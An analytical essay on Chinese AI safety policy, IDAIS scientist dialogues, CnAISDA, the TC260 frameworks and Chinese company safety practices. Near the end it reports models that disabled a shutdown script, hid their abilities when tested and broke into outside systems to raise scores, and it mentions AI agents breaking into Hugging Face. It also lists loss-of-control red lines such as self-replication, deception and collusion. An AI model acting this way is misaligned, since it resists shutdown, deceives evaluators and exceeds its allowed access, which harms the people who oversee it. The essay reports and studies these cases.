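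Attacks have become faster and cheaper, much as the London signatories expected. But the NCSC's November account does not support their forecast about state-level capabilities. The agency found nothing new in the weaknesses that attackers were exploiting, and said the tools gave them no new capability. By December it was more alarmed, and published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Even so, a model's ability to do something does not mean that a petty criminal has access to that model. The forecast will be hard to judge in any case, because the signatories never defined "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities". Few people would dispute the forecast if a small gang shut down a power grid, but most plausible attacks would leave room for argument.

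### Whether to delay open-weight models

The London signatories' most contentious request was that governments and developers agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger tests before release and, where necessary, a delay. They wanted a "legal compact" to fix these rules because they did not trust voluntary commitments alone, but they left open whether they meant a treaty, national laws or contracts. They thought delay was especially important for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

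This is awkward for China, where developers have promoted open-weight models partly as a tool for defenders. Security teams can inspect such a model, modify it and run it on their own machines. There is at least one good example of this. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI), after more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful (The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026)). Z.AI's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing red lines, and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the Venice statement.

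The same openness helps attackers, as the NCSC's remark about cheap open models suggests. The London signatories described the safeguards on open-weight models as fragile and easy to bypass. One of the few alternatives they offered was removing dangerous biological material from the training data, but they doubted this would last.

They answered the defenders' argument by proposing early access for "validated defenders", who could repair flaws before the model's general release. This would work well for a national grid operator that is already on a list. But Hugging Face might not have been on one, and a company in the middle of a break-in can't wait weeks for approval. Still, a delay of a few months would harm defenders less than a permanent ban, and Hugging Face could still have had GLM-5.2 in July if Z.AI had released it early enough. The defensive case is therefore a good reason to keep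 delays short and approvals quick, but not to eliminate delays.

The political objection is harder to answer. In September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that closed American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. An official who believes that will not want Chinese companies to hold back models that Chinese defenders can use, unless American companies accept comparable limits. Yao and Zhang signed the request for delay anyway, which is some evidence that they will back measures that would disadvantage Chinese industry.

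### Other papers and letters

Yao and Zhang also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Bengio led and the journal *Science* published in May 2024. The paper repeated the demand for a third of research spending and went further on state power than most of the IDAIS statements, calling on governments to be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable models and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Bengio chairs and the British government publishes, lists both men as senior advisers, which shows that they helped with the review but not that they agree with all of it.

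Open letters are a weaker guide to what signatories think, because they are short and people sign them without negotiating the text. One example is the 2025 letter on superintelligence, which Digitimes reported that Yao had signed. Another is the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng Yi, who signed at three IDAIS meetings, also signed that statement, according to MIRI. A separate call for international red lines in 2025 had more than 200 prominent supporters, according to Electronics Media, so the Beijing meeting's central idea had by then spread well beyond IDAIS.

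### What unofficial talks can do

None of these statements is binding. The Tsinghua scholar Dong Ting has described an "apparent consensus" in which experts identify the same risks at one conference after another (Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*). In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong wants scientists to work instead on checks that make deception harder and more costly. The Venice signatories had asked for much the same thing, which suggests that the problem is less what scientists write than what is done with it afterwards.

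Diplomats call such meetings Track 2, an informal channel for subjects that governments cannot or will not discuss in public (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). The best argument for them is that they can change what each side believes about the other. An American official might oppose safety rules because he assumes that China would ignore the danger and race ahead, and a Chinese official might assume the same about America. If leading scientists from both countries publicly share a fear, each official has some reason to doubt that assumption. Guest, Aird and Heide make this case in *International AI safety dialogues* (2023), and also warn that participants could damage their careers by seeming too friendly with an adversary, or could spread knowledge of how to build more powerful systems. Heide later led the Safe AI Forum, so he has an interest in the conclusion.

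The argument has a gap, because a scientist's fear does not show what his government will do. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government than Americans have to theirs. Those ties may limit what the Chinese scientists can say, but they also make a Chinese signature more informative, since Beijing presumably could have discouraged it. The channel from scientists to government looks weaker on the American side. IDAIS has met twice in China, twice in England and once in Italy, but never in the United States. The organisers' accounts describe meetings with senior Chinese officials but none with serving American ones.

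Supporters often point to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met from 1957. Gardels, who co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, credits the conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and hopes that "disinterested scientists" can do the same for AI. But the group has included the heads of AI companies, who are not disinterested. The comparison also makes AI diplomacy look more promising than it is, because no instrument can detect from abroad what a data centre is training, whereas seismometers can detect a large nuclear explosion from another continent.

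In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Zhang made the bolder claim that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements to write policy. He did not name a policy, and he is one of the founders of IDAIS. Governments have since moved closer to one of the Venice proposals, incident reporting. The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to start a new round of AI safety talks, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. By September, two years after the scientists had asked for incident reporting, a proposal called for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). But hotlines between nuclear powers are much older than IDAIS, and the break-ins of summer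 2026 gave both governments a reason to want one that was unrelated to the IDAIS statements.

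## What changed in China's safety research and policy

Dates alone are weak evidence for Zhang's claim that governments have used IDAIS statements to write policy. Nearly everything in Chinese AI safety happened after October 2023, but much of it would probably have happened anyway, because ChatGPT was then less than a year old and Britain and the United States were about to announce their safety institutes. A founding role is much better evidence that Yao or Zhang brought about a change. Shared staff or unusual shared wording is weaker evidence than a founding role, but still worth looking for.

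### CnAISDA

Yao had a founding role in CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues trace the idea to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, which China attended and where the first two institutes were newly announced. In June 2024, at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference, several Chinese panellists became more receptive to a Chinese institute after comments from the US-based physicist Max Tegmark. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role, and websites appeared that purported to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi, who was ahead of most of these groups, showed a slide at the United Nations in September 2024 naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name.

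CnAISDA joined existing bodies into a network, so the government did not have to choose among them. They include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). The unusual member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, an arm of the industry ministry that coordinates trade bodies such as the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to represent development interests.

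Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the launch of CnAISDA on the sidelines of the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Singer and colleagues list Yao, but not Zhang, among four notable figures who built the network. The others are Xue, Zeng and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who leads a security centre at Tsinghua and was the network's public champion. Yao deserves a share of the credit, but it would be a mistake to call CnAISDA his creation, because nobody has published an account of how the four divided the work.

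The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris resembles an IDAIS statement in places. It calls for scientific agreement on red lines, and for early-warning thresholds for systems "that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Venice signatories had asked for similar thresholds five months earlier. Yao and Xue worked on both projects, so the similarity is probably not a coincidence. The document also encourages countries to invest more in safety research, but it does not repeat the earlier demand for a specific share, whether a third or a tenth.

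CnAISDA does less than foreign institutes. When Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025, it mainly represented China abroad and did not test models. They found no separate staff or budget, whereas the British institute had more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and "safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in the Chinese one. Some of its members, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, test models, but they were already doing so.

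Its first major public event after Paris was a three-hour session at WAIC in July 2025. None of the conference's main sessions had focused on safety before, according to Concordia AI. Yao took part, and an official from China's economic planning agency publicly confirmed for the first time that the network had government support. Shortly before the conference, Yao had joined the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and two American technology executives at a meeting with Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The official account doesn't specify which risks they discussed, but it shows that Yao can reach a Politburo member when AI safety is on the agenda. This is better evidence of his access than guesses about who lectures at study sessions.

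### Research groups and careers

Chinese research on frontier AI safety has grown quickly. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted about six papers a month for most of 2023 and nearly 15 a month over the next six months. The 2026 edition counted around 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The number of key research groups rose from 11 to 28 between the two editions, and 20 of the 28 are at universities. The early paper counts are averages and the later ones are for single months, so they are not strictly comparable, but the growth is too large to be explained by that difference.

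ChatGPT is a likelier cause of the first jump than Yao and Zhang. The jump came in the six months or so after the Oxford meeting, but research takes time, and many of those researchers had probably started work before October 2023.

Evidence from the two men's own institutes is thin. Tsinghua IIIS reports that the Safe AI Forum sent a delegation to Yao's College of AI for a safety seminar in March 2026, a month before the London meeting. The seminar shows that the college discusses safety, but not that it has a research programme on it. Concordia AI's 2024 report lists one paper from Zhang's AIR on alignment, meaning work to make AI systems do what people intend. The researchers argued that a software agent must follow its user's intentions, cope with its surroundings and respect limits on time and money, all at once. An agent that books a flight, for example, has to find the right city,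 handle a website that has changed and stay within the budget. This work is useful, but only loosely related to the loss of control that Zhang warns about.

Students whom Yao or Zhang persuades to work on safety may also struggle to find jobs. EconoTimes reports that Nick Corvino, writing in ChinaTalk, found few established full-time posts for independent safety researchers and described their funding as "basically no money". Foreign charities can't easily fund such posts, because Chinese law requires them to register an office or work through a Chinese partner. A young researcher who wants to work on safety therefore needs a job at a university, a company or a state laboratory.

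The largest of those laboratories in this field is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-authors roughly one in ten of the papers. In July 2025 it published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, written with Concordia AI. The framework sets red lines, and early-warning indicators below them, in seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs without human control
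- strategic deception
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The laboratory then tested 18 leading models against these limits. Its list covers four of the five IDAIS-Beijing red lines but does not include the fifth, power seeking, as a separate item. Neither Yao nor Zhang is known to have taken part in the framework. The two projects do share people, since the laboratory co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai that same week and some of its scientists signed the statement. But Concordia AI notes that the framework closely resembles those of foreign developers, which would explain most of the overlap. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had proposed warning lines and red lines at WAIC a year earlier, as part of his "45-degree law" that safety should improve in step with capability.

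Zeng directs a separate organisation, Beijing-AISI, which works for the city of Beijing and has its own test suite, ForesightSafety Bench. Yao and Zhang have no known role at Beijing-AISI either.

More research has not yet made models safer overall. Concordia AI, which runs a platform that tests frontier models for dangerous behaviour, reported in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold.

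### Loss of control in official documents

In September 2024, six months after the Beijing red lines, the standards committee TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. According to The Straits Times, it was the first such Chinese document to explicitly describe a loss-of-control scenario. The framework does not rule out that a future AI could acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

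Copying and power seeking are also the first two IDAIS-Beijing red lines, but the two documents otherwise match poorly. Self-awareness is not among the red lines, and the IDAIS signatories wanted to prohibit copying and power seeking, whereas the framework's scenario only describes them as a danger. The drafters could also have found the ideas elsewhere. By May 2024 researchers at Tianjin University had built a set of tests for language models that covered both "self-awareness" and "power-seeking". Premier Li Qiang talked about red lines for AI at Davos in January 2024, two months before the Beijing meeting. He might have taken the phrase from the Oxford statement, but it was not a rare one.

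The September 2025 version added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to the scenario. It also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

By September 2026, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) was citing reports of models that had disabled a shutdown script to keep working, hidden their abilities when they noticed a test, and broken into real outside systems to improve their scores. These examples resemble the behavior that the IDAIS rule against deception covers, and they fit Yao's prediction that intelligent models will deceive people. But the framework attributes them to industry reports, and that summer's break-ins would have alarmed a standards committee even without IDAIS.

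One piece of wording in the 2026 framework can be traced more confidently, to the Politburo's study session in April 2025, at which Zheng Nanning lectured. The framework calls for legal rules, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and the last three items match the official account of that session. Three months later, Zheng warned at WAIC that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond human control. If a single scientist brought this concern to the Party's leaders, it is at least as likely to have been Zheng as Yao.

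Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two bodies that helped draft the framework, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the CAC. Neither is Yao's or Zhang's institute. Research institutes and companies that Xinhua does not name also helped, so somebody from Tsinghua may have contributed.

Xi attended WAIC for the first time in July 2026 and said there that AI should "always remain under human control". This is the most authoritative statement of the idea so far, but Xue's committee had put it in its ethical norms in 2021, a vice-minister had repeated it at Bletchley, and Li Qiang had said much the same at WAIC in 2025. If a Chinese academic influenced Xi's statement, it was more likely Xue than Yao or Zhang.

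The frameworks are guidance, and the CAC has been slow to add binding law. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the annual updates are a way for the CAC to keep its influence in the meantime, and academic debates have had limited effect on policy. The more specific rules concern AI agents. Under guidelines from May 2026, developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and final decisions stay with the user.

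The term *anquan* also still covers a wide range of risks. The 2026 framework discusses models that resist shutdown and, two pages later, lists foreign export controls on chips among AI's inherent *anquan* risks.

### What companies promised and what they published

In December 2024 an industry alliance guided by the industry ministry published safety commitments signed by 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Their promises included setting up safety teams and testing their models. A revised version with 22 signatories was released seven months later at the WAIC session of CnAISDA, the network Yao helped to found, which gives him an indirect link to the commitments. The revision added a promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields" but did not define them, and the accompanying examples of good practice were too generic to show what any one company does.

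Few companies publish their safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021, and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6% (China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026)). Only nine of the models had published results by launch. The percentage probably makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are, because the 857 models must include many minor variants that nobody would expect to come with a full safety report. Companies also test in private. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly evaluates its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. Still, nine is very few for five years of releases, and people outside a company can't be reassured by results they haven't seen.

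Staffing is not much better. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate that each of the main Chinese companies has only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. CMLKevin and Sun run a safety community that is looking for funding, so they have some reason to stress the shortage. If the hypothetical developer pays its researchers 2 million yuan each, ten of them would cost 20 million yuan, a tenth of even the smallest version of Zhang's 10% proposal. Computing would add to that, but probably not enough to reach the proposed amount.

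Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, offers one reason for the low numbers. He told Thompson (*How China Thinks About AI*, 2026) that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to rely on American work on alignment and security. That saves money as long as the Americans solve the problem first and publish the solution.

Chinese AI companies showed signs of change in autumn 2026. Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and ByteDance set up a new safety department. Z.AI's chief executive had signed the Beijing red lines, so IDAIS may have had some influence there, but by then American developers were also restricting their strongest models.

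### Other explanations

In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Channing Lee (2026) argues that the main Chinese debate is between control and speed, and that officials worry most about AI weakening the Communist Party's control over information and social order. Lee asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control. Lee also thinks the people who study frontier risks have far less institutional authority than the security and industrial ministries.

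A concern for political control could explain China's rules on deepfakes and chatbots, but a government that cared only about control would have little reason to write about software that copies itself. Somebody with technical knowledge must have persuaded officials to take that danger seriously.

Yao and Zhang were not the only people who may have influenced these changes. Fu led work on a set of AI principles in 2019 that included controllability. Zeng has warned the UN Security Council about the risk of human extinction. Xue was the lead drafter of a July 2024 Chinese paper that described AI safety as a global public good. Two months later the Venice signatories used the same idea as their headline, so IDAIS and its Chinese participants seem to have influenced each other.

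The government also wanted a place in international talks. Singer and colleagues think this was probably its main reason for backing CnAISDA, and the lack of a Chinese version of CnAISDA's website fits that view. The creation of institutes abroad prompted China to set up its own, and Canada, France and India had already provided a model by choosing networks of existing bodies. Beijing has since gone further by founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. A government that wants to be heard on AI safety needs scientists whom foreigners already respect. Yao was an obvious choice, so this aim made him more useful to Beijing, whatever officials thought of his fears.

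The simplest explanation is that AI became more capable. ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributes most of the official concern to the technology's progress and some of the rest to Chinese groups that raised the issue. That seems about right. Yao and Zhang could have contributed, but as two members of a fairly large group.

### Growth first, and distrust of American warnings

Safety remains secondary to growth. The 2026 framework calls innovation the "first priority" in the same sentence that gives development and safety equal weight. Under its "AI+" plan, the government aims to raise adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. AI Safety in China reported that one major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape control, but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

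In September 2026 several American AI leaders called for slower development. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". In an essay that month, the state security minister worried mainly about deepfakes and influence operations that could damage social stability, and did not mention human extinction, according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Another common response is that China could simply switch off a rogue AI and black out the internet (The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026)). This might work for a system in a Chinese data centre, but not for a copy running abroad.

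Much of the scepticism is about Americans rather than about AI. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some Chinese experts ask why the United States presents itself as the leader on safety when it lacks even a basic federal law on AI. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher whose blog post went viral that month, expected AI to overtake him at his job within a year and described his industry as a cruel arms race. But he trusted neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to share the most advanced AI, and wanted it open and cheap for everyone (Irene Zhang, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, 2026). People who think like Liu would see the London signatories' request to delay open-weight models as helping the companies they trust least.

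Despite this distrust, the two governments agreed later in September to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and open a channel for reporting incidents, though neither agreed to slow down. On 16 November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival, but it did not call for slower development either. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Sheehan called the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.
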